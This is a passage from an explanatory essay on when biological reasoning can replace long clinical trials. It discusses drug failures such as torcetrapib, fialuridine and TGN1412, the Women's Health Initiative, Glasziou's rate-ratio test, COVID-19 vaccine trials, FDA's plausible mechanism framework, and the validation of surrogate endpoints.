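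A cheap experiment on rats could have shown that torcetrapib had a second action. But nobody knew the combined effect of all the drug's actions on survival, which mattered most, and experts still disagree about the reasons for that effect.

### Hormone therapy and the Women's Health Initiative

For hormone therapy, doctors had records of heart attacks in many thousands of women, so they did not have to infer heart attacks from cholesterol or premature beats.

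It was biologically reasonable to think that oestrogen protected women from heart disease. Women tend to develop heart disease several years later than men, and their risk rises around the menopause, when the body makes less oestrogen. Laboratory experiments suggested that oestrogen widens blood vessels and limits scarring in the heart. Women who took hormones after the menopause also had fewer heart attacks than women who did not. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled many such studies and put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the womb. American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

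The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) gave more than 16,000 women either the combined hormones or a placebo. Its investigators stopped this part of the study in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. The hazard ratio was 1.29 for coronary heart disease and 1.41 for stroke. The confidence interval for heart disease ran from 1.02 to 1.63, so the evidence of harm was not overwhelming, but the result was very hard to reconcile with a one-third reduction in risk. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that a separate trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, showed little effect on heart disease (hazard ratio 0.94) and more strokes (1.35).

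The earlier studies had compared women who chose hormones with women who did not. Those who chose them tended to be better off, to smoke less and to see a doctor more often, all of which go with fewer heart attacks. Many studies also counted women who were already taking hormones when the study began. In the WHI and an earlier trial called HERS, the extra cardiovascular events came in the first year, so a study of established users would have left out many of the women the hormones had harmed. The pooled estimate for oestrogen had a narrow margin of error, 0.65 to 0.75, but including more women would not have removed these biases.

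A careful reasoner could have discovered much of this from existing data, for example by checking whether hormone users also had fewer deaths from causes that hormones cannot affect, such as car crashes. If so, users and non-users must have differed in other ways. HERS, which studied women who already had heart disease, had found no overall benefit by 1998. All this was reason enough to doubt the expected protection well before 2002. But doubting a benefit is much easier than predicting an increase in strokes, and no quick laboratory test would have settled the matter. The hormones improved cholesterol levels but also made blood more likely to clot, and finding out which effect mattered more required following women who took them for years.

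Some specialists think the original reasoning was partly right. Most women in the WHI started hormones long after menopause, whereas women in ordinary practice usually start near it. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that in the combined-hormone trial, the relative risk of heart disease was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 at ten to nineteen years and 1.71 after that. *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* goes further and treats the WHI's first reports as misleading about younger women. The trend is plausible and matters for women deciding about treatment now, but it comes from dividing up one trial after the fact, and a relative risk of 0.89 in a subgroup is weak evidence of protection. If the timing account is correct, the missing fact was how the hormones' effect changes with age, which nobody had tested in either group of women.

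### Fialuridine

Hepatitis B virus has to copy its DNA inside liver cells. Fialuridine resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and interferes with the copying. In laboratory cells, it took about 380 times as much of the drug to harm the cells as to block the virus, according to *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys showed no liver damage at up to 1,000 times the human dose. Researchers had also treated 67 patients for two to four weeks without seeing liver damage.

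In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health began giving fialuridine to 15 patients for a planned six months. Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* describes an encouraging first eight weeks, with much less virus in the blood and few side effects. By week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure; five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. Five patients who had taken the drug for less than four weeks showed no damage.

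Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have their own DNA. Fialuridine gets into that DNA and blocks the enzyme that copies it. The cell keeps working for weeks with the mitochondria it has, then runs short of energy as they fail. Human mitochondria appear to have a transporter that lets the drug in, and rodent mitochondria lack it, according to *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl) for Fabrication of a 3D* cell model. If that explanation is complete, no dose given to mice would have revealed the danger.

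By the rule of three, finding no liver damage in 67 patients rules out a rate above about 4.5%, but only for damage that appears within a month. In the longer trial, nearly half of the patients developed liver failure.

But there had been a warning in the earlier, shorter studies, where three people died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis within six months of treatment. Investigators re-examined those deaths after the 1993 trial and concluded that the drug might have caused them. Patients with chronic hepatitis do sometimes die of liver disease, so each death could be explained without blaming the drug. Someone who considered all four together might have noticed that they came late and that one involved a different organ. The drug's chemistry was another clue, because by 1990 doctors had linked long-term use of zidovudine, an HIV drug that also imitates thymidine, to damaged mitochondria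 in muscle.

None of this would have proved that fialuridine was deadly, since people were living longer by taking zidovudine. But it would have justified a laboratory test of whether human liver cells lose their mitochondrial DNA after weeks of exposure. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that in a later test, fialuridine harmed cultured human liver cells at about 5 micromoles per litre but did not cause the same level of harm in rat cells even at 100. Peltz and Glenn also reproduced the liver failure in mice whose livers were made largely of human cells. Neither system existed in 1993, although researchers could have tried cruder tests on human cells.

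Of the five cases, fialuridine best supports the idea that better reasoning could prevent disasters. Some of the facts were in old patient files and the chemistry of a different drug. The rest required an experiment that somebody could have requested, but it would still have taken weeks to run.

### TGN1412

On March 13, 2006, doctors at a London research unit gave six healthy young men an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with failing organs, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

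TeGenero, which developed the antibody TGN1412, hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 can activate them through CD28 alone. Activating T cells could worsen an autoimmune disease, but in mice and rats, similar antibodies mainly caused regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells, to multiply, and the animals' autoimmune disease improved.

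The company tested safety in monkeys because their CD28 closely matches the human molecule, but monkeys and humans have it on different cells. In humans, CD28 is also on effector memory T cells, which live in the body's tissues and respond quickly to infections the body has had before. In the volunteers, these cells released large amounts of cytokines, the signals that drive inflammation. The monkeys' effector memory cells do not carry CD28. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew about this difference in 2006. Researchers did not publish this explanation until 2010.

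A laboratory could have found the decisive missing fact in days. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, put the antibody on T cells from both species. The human cells reacted strongly and went on to make large amounts of inflammatory cytokines, while the monkey cells did not react. Cell tests are not a perfect safeguard, because the result depends on how the test is set up. When other researchers mixed the antibody with fresh human blood cells, the cells barely responded. The researchers saw a strong response only after fixing the antibody to a surface. Running only the simpler test in 2005 might have made a company more confident that the antibody was safe.

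*Living in LALA land?* notes that scientists already knew that molecules of this kind could make T cells multiply and release inflammatory cytokines, and TeGenero had chosen TGN1412 for its unusually strong signal. Even without knowing about memory cells, a cautious reasoner could have concluded that the monkey data might be a poor guide to the dose. The doctors could also have treated one volunteer and waited a day before treating the next. That would have prevented five of the six injuries and added less than a week to the trial.

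TGN1412 is a poor argument for long trials, because giving it to one person would have shown the harm in less than a day. It is better evidence that a large safety margin in another species means little when nobody has checked that the drug acts on the same cells in that species as in humans.

### How often trials contradict accepted practice

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often biological reasoning fails. Surveys of medical reversals come closer to measuring that. A reversal occurs when a new, usually better trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than the treatment it replaced.

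Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues found 396 such reversals among more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals, or about 13% of the trials (*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials*, 2019). (Vinay Prasad, a co-author, later helped make a single trial the FDA's usual requirement.) Many of those trials tested new treatments, however, so they could not have reversed an established practice. An earlier survey by Prasad and others covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and looked separately at the 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

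The rate of reversals looks much lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials published from 2009 to 2018, which is 4% of all the trials, or 13% of the 495 that tested established practices. Differences in definitions and journals may explain part of the gap. Part of it may also be real, since cancer drugs usually have to pass a controlled trial before doctors adopt them.

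These percentages don't measure the share of all medical practices that do not work, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so they might test 60 of the useless ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. Then 40% of the trials would contradict accepted practice, although only 10% of practices were useless. Leading journals also prefer surprising results, which raises the percentage further. The percentage could instead be too low in fields where doctors are so sure of a treatment that they consider a trial unethical, as many once did with drugs that calm the heartbeat.

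Some reversals will themselves be mistakes, because a trial with 80% power misses one real effect in five. In the cancer survey, systematic reviews confirmed 20 of the reversals, but 41 involved practices that no systematic review had covered. Reversed practices seldom caused harm on the scale of CAST, and more often simply did not help.

The surveys also don't separate practices that doctors adopted because of a biological theory from those they adopted because of small trials, observational studies or habit. For drugs, the phase 3 pass rate of 55% may be a better guide, because Chancellor counted programmes in general, not only those that had aroused suspicion. Nearly every drug that reaches phase 3 has a plausible mechanism and encouraging results in patients. Some of the other 45% stopped for commercial reasons, but that is still a high failure rate for predictions that companies backed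 with hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even that figure leaves out treatments that work so quickly and well that doctors can see the benefit for themselves. Nobody runs large placebo trials of these treatments, so their successes appear in none of these counts.

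## When is a long trial unnecessary?

In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected a purified extract of animal pancreas into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old dying of type 1 diabetes. The extract contained insulin, the hormone his pancreas had stopped making. Within a day his blood sugar fell from 520 milligrams per decilitre to 120. Children with the disease usually died within a year or two of diagnosis, and the best treatment, a near-starvation diet, only delayed death. The next few patients also improved, and doctors adopted insulin without a randomised trial.

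Doctors did not need a long trial to see that insulin worked, because children in Thompson's condition never recovered on their own and the change came within hours of the injection. They later needed a long trial to learn how strictly patients should control their blood sugar over a lifetime. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial followed 1,441 patients for an average of six and a half years and found in 1993 that strict control cut the risk of developing eye damage by about three-quarters.

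### How large the effect has to be

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, collected treatments that doctors had accepted without randomised trials. Their list includes insulin, ether, blood transfusion after severe bleeding, and electric shocks to restart a normal heartbeat. They then proposed a test for such cases, which compares the treatment's effect (the signal) with what would have happened anyway (the noise):

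rate ratio = rate of recovery with treatment / rate of recovery without it

One of their examples is a plastic bead stuck in a child's nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. Nobody can divide by a recovery rate of zero, so the authors count half a recovery for the time before treatment:

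(1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

A slower treatment can also produce a high ratio if the condition is stable. If a birthmark has not changed in 120 months and fades within 3 months of laser treatment, the ratio is (1/3) / (0.5/120), or 80.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a randomised trial is unnecessary when the probability that chance produced the difference is below 1% and the rate ratio is above about 10. Simulations suggest that hidden differences between patients would have to be implausibly large to produce a ratio that high. They admit that the threshold is a matter of judgment. They also warn that doctors tend to report their successes, so one striking case is not enough. In the only series they found of mothers blowing into a child's mouth to dislodge a bead from the nose, the method worked for 15 of 19 children.

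Most modern drugs fall far short of a ratio of 10. Daraxonrasib, which impressed cancer specialists, cut the death rate to 40% of the comparison group's, a ratio of 2.5. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has lower thresholds, but they only justify more trust in an observational study. According to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, reviewers can raise their rating of the evidence by one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and by two levels for a fivefold change. The early studies of hormone therapy found relative risks of about 0.7, an effect too small to raise the rating by even one level.

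The natural course of the disease matters as much as the drug. Colds go away on their own, arthritis comes and goes, and most people at risk of a stroke will not have one this year. Suppose a drug prevented every heart attack in people with a yearly risk of 2%. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect only one heart attack a year without the drug, so a year with none would not show that the drug worked. If researchers followed 300 patients for a year and saw none, the probability of that result with an ineffective drug would be about 0.2%. Counting zero heart attacks as half of one, as before, the rate ratio would be 12.

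A perfect heart drug could therefore pass both tests in a year with no control group, if the 2% risk was right. But people who volunteer for studies are often healthier than average. If the volunteers' true risk was 1%, the ratio would be 6, the probability of getting the result by chance would be about 5%, and the drug would fail both tests. A control group removes this doubt by showing the volunteers' risk without the drug.

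Effects this large are rare, and many shrink when the trials are repeated. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) examined about 85,000 comparisons from systematic reviews. In about one in ten, the first trial had found at least a fivefold change in the odds of an outcome. When other researchers repeated those trials, about 90% of the effects became smaller. Only one treatment, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs, had a very large and well-supported effect on deaths. Treatments like insulin hardly appear in such reviews, so the survey probably understates how common very large effects are.

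Dostarlimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, is a recent candidate for the list. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a trial in patients whose rectal cancers had a particular defect in DNA repair. In all of the first 12 patients the tumour disappeared, and they skipped the usual chemotherapy, radiation and surgery. By 2025, tumours had disappeared in 49 out of 49 patients. Rectal tumours almost never disappear on their own, so nobody needs a control group to know that the drug destroys them. But these patients gave up an operation that cures many people, and only several years of follow-up can establish how often the cancer returns without it.

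### Parachutes

Doctors who think a trial unnecessary often say that nobody has run one for parachutes. The comparison comes from a 2003 joke article in the *BMJ* by Gordon Smith and Jill Pell. They reported finding no randomised trials of parachutes and suggested that the keenest advocates of trials volunteer for one.

Parachutes easily pass Glasziou's test. American skydivers die in roughly one jump in 300,000, while almost everyone who falls from that height without a parachute dies, so the ratio of death rates is in the hundreds of thousands. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and Mailankody, 2018) checked 822 articles that cited the parachute joke. Of these, 35 compared a particular medical practice to a parachute or defended it with the joke's argument. Many of those practices had been tested in randomised trials, and only a minority of the tested ones had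 shown a clear benefit.

That is a good reason to distrust the comparison when somebody makes it. But we can't infer much from it about how many treatments really are like parachutes, because doctors make the argument only when other people doubt a treatment, and so don't write articles defending uncontroversial ones such as stitches.

A second joke paper makes the opposite point. In 2018 Robert Yeh and his colleagues randomly gave 23 volunteers either a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from an aircraft parked on the ground. Nobody in either group was hurt. If doctors are so sure a treatment works that they keep their sickest patients out of the trial, researchers may test it only on people who hardly need it and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

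### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Glasziou's test relies on seeing the effect. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, asks when an account of how a treatment works can be evidence before anyone has seen it work. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011), he argues that good controlled studies can establish that a treatment works even if nobody knows how. Mechanistic reasoning can also count as evidence, he argues, but only if it meets two conditions.

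First, the account must be a chain of inference from the treatment to an outcome patients care about, with independent evidence for each link and no important gaps. Second, the reasoner must allow for the body's complexity. A link may hold only some of the time, the body may compensate, and the treatment may have other effects that work against the intended one. The reasoning behind the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST fails the first condition, because nobody had shown that suppressing premature beats prevents deaths. The reasoning behind torcetrapib fails the second, because the drug also acted outside the pathway it was designed for.

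Phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, comes close to meeting both conditions. Children with it lack a working enzyme for breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein. It builds up in the blood and damages the brain, so eating less of it should help. In the early 1950s Horst Bickel and his colleagues in Birmingham put a two-year-old girl on a diet low in phenylalanine, and she improved over the following months. They then added phenylalanine back without telling her mother, and the girl quickly got worse. There were few steps between the diet and its effect, and they could test the main one in a single child. They could not learn how long the diet should last this way. Doctors used to stop it in mid-childhood, but changed their advice after years of follow-up showed that many of those patients did worse.

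Critics reply that nobody can tell in advance whether an account is complete. The doctors who prescribed heart-rhythm drugs did not think theirs had a gap. Uncertainty also accumulates. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument is right only 59% of the time, even before considering side effects. And when an account is complete, the effect is often large and quick enough for doctors to see directly, as with treatment for phenylketonuria, so they hardly need the argument.

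Other philosophers think Howick gives mechanisms too little weight. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a cause, medicine needs evidence of both a difference in outcomes and how that difference arises. Without evidence of how it arises, it is hard to rule out a fluke or to judge whether a result applies to other patients.

Howick's conditions are useful as a list of things to check, even though the critics are right that completeness is hard to prove. Many of the checks are quick, as the right cell test of TGN1412 would have been.

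### The COVID-19 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are probably the best modern example of a design that was right from the start. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna, a biotechnology company, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen their vaccine's sequence. The vaccine carries instructions for making the virus's spike protein, so the immune system can learn to recognise it before encountering the virus. The design did not change during the next eleven months of testing.

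| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design to first volunteer | January 13 to March 16 | 9 weeks |
| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 19 weeks |
| Phase 3 to first efficacy result | July 27 to November 16 | 16 weeks |
| First result to US authorisation | November 16 to December 18 | 4½ weeks |

The two-day design relied on years of earlier work. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had found two small changes that hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes it a better target for antibodies. Other scientists had spent more than a decade learning how to get mRNA into cells without provoking a harmful reaction.

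Moderna's phase 3 trial enrolled about 30,400 people. Its main analysis included 196 cases of COVID-19, 11 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94.1%. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine or a placebo to about 43,400 people and recorded 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 95%. The FDA had asked for at least 50%, and many experts had said they would be satisfied with 70%.

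Those results correspond to ratios of about 17 and 20, well above Glasziou's threshold. Yet no doctor could have seen the effect by vaccinating patients and watching them, because only about 1% of the placebo groups fell ill during the trials. Infection rates also changed from week to week and from town to town, so past rates would have been a poor comparison. The trials had to be large because cases were rare, but they could be short because infection rates were high that autumn and the effect was large.

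Researchers also used the months of testing to choose a dose and a vaccine candidate. In Moderna's first trial, 3 of the 14 people on the highest dose had severe reactions after their second injection, and the company chose a lower dose. BioNTech tested several candidates and picked the one that caused fewer fevers and chills for a similar antibody response. Researchers also had to check that vaccination did not make a later infection worse, as it had in the 1960s with a vaccine against RSV, a common childhood virus, when two infants died.

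The closest thing to a control for this reasoning is the vaccine from CureVac, a German company. It also used mRNA to make the spike protein, with the same two changes, so an argument from mechanism in early 2020 would have supported it about as strongly as the other two vaccines. But in a trial of about 40,000 people, its efficacy was only 48%. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac used unmodified mRNA, which limited the dose people could tolerate, and its volunteers were also exposed to newer variants of the virus.

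With hindsight, skipping the trials of the two successful vaccines would have saved lives, though fewer than the length of the delay suggests. The companies made doses while the trials ran, and supplies were still short for months after authorisation. Researchers could also have got an earlier estimate of efficacy by deliberately infecting vaccinated young volunteers. That would have been a reasonable risk in a pandemic, but they would have learned little about protection in people over 70, who were most likely to die.

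Some harms appeared only after mass vaccination. In the first weeks of the American campaign, severe allergic reactions followed about 11 in every million first doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, also followed vaccination, mainly in young men and teenage boys. Among American boys aged 16 and 17, doctors reported about 106 cases per million second doses of the same vaccine, or roughly 1 in 9,400. By the rule of three, a trial would have had to vaccinate about 28,000 boys of that age to be likely to see one case, which is more than the number of people of all ages in Pfizer's vaccine group.

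The trials had also been too short to measure how long protection lasts. When researchers followed Pfizer's volunteers for up to six months, efficacy was 96% in the first two months and 84% after four months. By then the companies had begun offering the vaccine to people in the placebo groups, which was fair to the volunteers but ended the comparison. The Omicron variant, which no trial in 2020 could have tested the vaccines against, appeared in November 2021. In England, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine gave about 66% protection against symptomatic Omicron infection soon after the second dose and about 9% after six months, although protection against severe disease fell much less.

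### Treatments for one patient

A randomised trial is impossible when only one person in the world can take the drug. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which leaves the liver unable to clear ammonia, a toxic waste product of protein. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia identified the mutation responsible and built a treatment to correct it. They used a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA, and a guide RNA, which directs the editor to the right place. They went from diagnosis to treatment in six months, according to NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease* (2025). *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* describes how, in that time, they tested the treatment in cells carrying the mutation, in mice for efficacy and in monkeys for toxicity.

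KJ had his first two infusions at about seven and eight months old, and a third in April 2025. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* reports that in the seven weeks after the first infusion, he could eat more protein and his doctors halved the dose of his nitrogen-removing medicine. He also had several viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. He had no serious side effects, only a temporary rise in liver enzymes.

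Doctors understand how this treatment works about as well as they understand any treatment, and the disease does not normally improve by itself. The result is still less clear-cut than the bead in the nostril. KJ's doctors knew he had been treated when they decided to reduce his medicine, and they did not count the corrected cells because taking a liver sample was too risky. The investigators called for longer follow-up.

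Prasad and Makary, then leading the FDA, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in November 2025. Three months later the agency set out the details in FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft that asks developers to do five things:

- identify a specific abnormality that causes the disease
- design a treatment that acts on it or close to it
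- know how the disease progresses without treatment
- confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target
- show that patients improved

The law firm McDermott stresses in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that this is not a new approval pathway and that the existing legal standards still apply. The proposal changes the kind of study that can meet them. The FDA expects one well-controlled study with confirming evidence, but the control can be the patient's own earlier condition or records of untreated patients. Developers have to explain why a randomised trial is not feasible. They should also start recording the patient's condition as soon as they identify the mutation, so that they have a baseline from the months it takes to make the drug. A simple before-and-after comparison may be enough if the effect is "dramatic or self-evident", comes quickly and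 is unlikely to have happened by itself. These criteria are close to Glasziou's test but set no numerical threshold.

The FDA issued a further draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on October 27, 2026, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas. It concerns diseases that different mutations in one gene can cause. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the trade association MichBio, a company could get approval for a family of treatments that differ in specified parts, such as the guide RNA. It could later add a version for a new mutation using laboratory tests and its existing patient data, without another clinical trial, but it would still have to check each version for unintended edits. The comment period closed on November 27, and as of late 2026 the whole approach rests on draft guidance that binds neither the FDA nor companies.

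MichBio notes that the October draft does not establish that laboratory results predict how patients will do. Making that prediction for a new guide RNA aimed at the same gene in the same organ takes few steps, and earlier patients provide good evidence for most of them. Harm is harder to predict. Two children with a severe epilepsy caused by mutations in the KCNT1 gene received a custom-made RNA drug designed to reduce the gene's activity. Both had fewer seizures, as expected from the mechanism, but both developed fluid build-up in the brain, and one died. The FDA expects little safety data at approval and will probably require companies to keep collecting it afterwards. If 30 patients take a treatment and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 10%.

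Parents of a child with a disease that kills half of those affected might well accept that risk. The legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe support the framework for very rare mutations but worry that the FDA will extend it much further. Their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), points out that the original proposal mentioned common diseases, and that a senior FDA official later said the agency would not limit the framework to ultra-rare ones. They also object that the FDA first announced the policy in a journal article, bypassing its own rules for public comment. Their worry about common diseases seems well founded, because most have several causes and vary widely between patients, which makes a before-and-after comparison much less reliable. Common diseases also have enough patients for a randomised trial.

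## Can an early measurement stand in for a slow outcome?

Instead of waiting years for enough patients to have a stroke, a company can often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. Blood pressure responds to a drug within weeks, and researchers can measure it in every patient. Using it in place of strokes, as a surrogate endpoint, could reduce a trial from many thousands of people over several years to a few hundred over a few months. The company still has to know that a drug that lowers blood pressure also prevents strokes.

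### Prentice's condition

Researchers are often tempted to pick any early measurement that correlates well with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued for a much stricter rule. If a treatment changes the surrogate, it should also change the true outcome, and if it leaves the surrogate alone, it should leave the outcome alone. To guarantee this, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. For a trial in which the outcome is death, the condition is:

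death rate, given the surrogate and the treatment = death rate, given the surrogate alone

Once researchers know how a patient's surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment the patient took should not improve their estimate of the patient's risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise changing it would make no difference.

Suppose tumours shrink in 20% of patients on the standard treatment. Patients whose tumours shrink have a 10% chance of dying in the next year, and the others have a 30% chance, so 26% die overall. A new drug shrinks tumours in 60% of patients. If Prentice's condition holds, deaths fall to 18%. But suppose the drug also damages the heart and adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk. Then 28% die, and the drug is worse than the standard treatment even though it shrinks tumours in three times as many patients. Among patients on the new drug, 20%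 of those whose tumours shrank die, against 40% of the rest. A doctor who looked only at these patients would see a strong correlation between tumour shrinkage and survival, and might well conclude that the drug was saving lives.

Torcetrapib improved cholesterol but increased deaths, and some heart-rhythm drugs suppressed premature beats but also increased deaths. FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guidance, refers to several cancer drug programmes in which early measurements did not match the effect on survival. In some of them, the drug acted against the tumour, but its toxicity caused more deaths than that effect prevented. The agency now recommends that companies plan to check survival for signs of harm in every randomised cancer trial.

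A surrogate can also miss a benefit. Changes in blood pressure may be a good way to compare two blood-pressure drugs, but would be a poor way to judge a cholesterol drug, which prevents heart attacks by another route. Prentice therefore defined a surrogate only for particular treatments. Timing also matters. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which Prentice cites, one group of men ended up with lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the other, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full benefit, and may never undo earlier damage.

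Even a surrogate that looks close to the outcome can be hard to define. Prentice's colleagues wanted to judge breast-screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be wide enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also had to be narrow enough that women with one had the same risk whether or not screening had found it. Widening the definition to satisfy the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Prentice ended his paper "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates.

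### Checking a surrogate against finished trials

One trial can hardly confirm Prentice's condition. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no effect left over once they have allowed for the surrogate, and failing to find such an effect is weak evidence that there is none. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. Statisticians now usually compare many trials instead:

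1. They collect finished randomised trials of similar treatments that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome.
2. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, usually as the logarithms of two hazard ratios.
3. They plot each trial as one point and fit a line, giving larger trials more weight.
4. They calculate R², the share of the variation in the effect on the outcome that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line.
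5. If the fit is good, they use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

*Correlation between surrogate endpoints and overall survival in unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma patients* did this for immunotherapy in liver cancer. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The fitted line was:

ln(HR for death) = −0.086 + 0.524 × ln(HR for progression or death)

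A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression or death should therefore have one of about 0.70 for death alone. But this estimate came from only nine comparisons. The margins of error ran from 0 to 0.97 for R² and from −0.67 to 1.72 for the slope. A negative slope would mean that drugs that delay progression more improve survival less. The trials enrolled more than 4,000 patients, but that was too few to show whether the surrogate was reliable, because each trial supplies only one or two points.

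Surrogates do only moderately well even in other cancers with more data. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* found an R² of 0.56 between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on survival. After radiotherapy for prostate cancer, doctors watch for a rise in a blood protein that usually means the cancer is back. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* found that a treatment's effect on the time to this rise predicted its effect on survival very poorly, with an R² of 0.16. R² rose to 0.56 with recurrence-free survival, which also counts deaths, but some of that improvement is automatic because the surrogate includes part of the outcome.

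Germany's institute for assessing medicines calls a surrogate highly reliable only if the whole margin of error for the correlation lies above 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. None of these surrogates meets that standard. People often rely on surrogates without such evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates in selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service will pay for, and found a reported measure of association for only six.

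Every point on such a plot comes from a trial that lasted long enough to measure the real outcome, so validating a new surrogate requires long trials that have already been completed. Those trials also have to resemble the new one, because a different kind of drug may have effects that bypass the surrogate. A very capable reasoner might propose a better surrogate than anyone has thought of, as some people hope AI will, but for the first drug of a new class there would be no completed trials of similar drugs to plot.

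In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, neither survival nor the response rate can quickly show whether a new drug is better, because newly diagnosed patients now live for a median of perhaps 7 to 10 years and more than 90% respond to modern treatment. Researchers have therefore turned to minimal residual disease, testing the bone marrow for as little as one tumour cell in 100,000. Several groups pooled finished trials to compare this measurement with later outcomes, and in April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to accept it for early approvals. The agency's draft guidance followed about 20 months later, as The Cancer Letter's *FDA’s guidance on MRD in MM goes beyond the ODAC vote* (2026) notes. That draft, FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), still tells companies to follow patients for progression and survival. A footnote adds that the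 pooled analyses included no trials of CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, so the FDA considers it unknown whether their results apply to that treatment.

### Viral load in HIV

The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is probably the most successful surrogate in medicine. An earlier candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, people without symptoms who started the drug zidovudine at once had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but after three years they were no less likely to have died or developed AIDS.

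Viral load was a better stand-in for illness and death. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, a 2002 guidance, describes how company, university and government scientists compared changes in viral load with illness and death in more than 5,000 patients from many trials. Patients whose viral load fell soon after treatment began were less likely to become sicker or die. This held for patients with high and low CD4 counts, for those who had taken other drugs before, and across different drug combinations. In 1997 the FDA's advisers agreed that a fall in viral load over 24 weeks could support early approval, and that a fall lasting at least 48 weeks could support full approval. BioCentury's *FDA HIV draft recommends seeking full approval* reports that by 2013 the agency was advising companies to seek full approval from the start.

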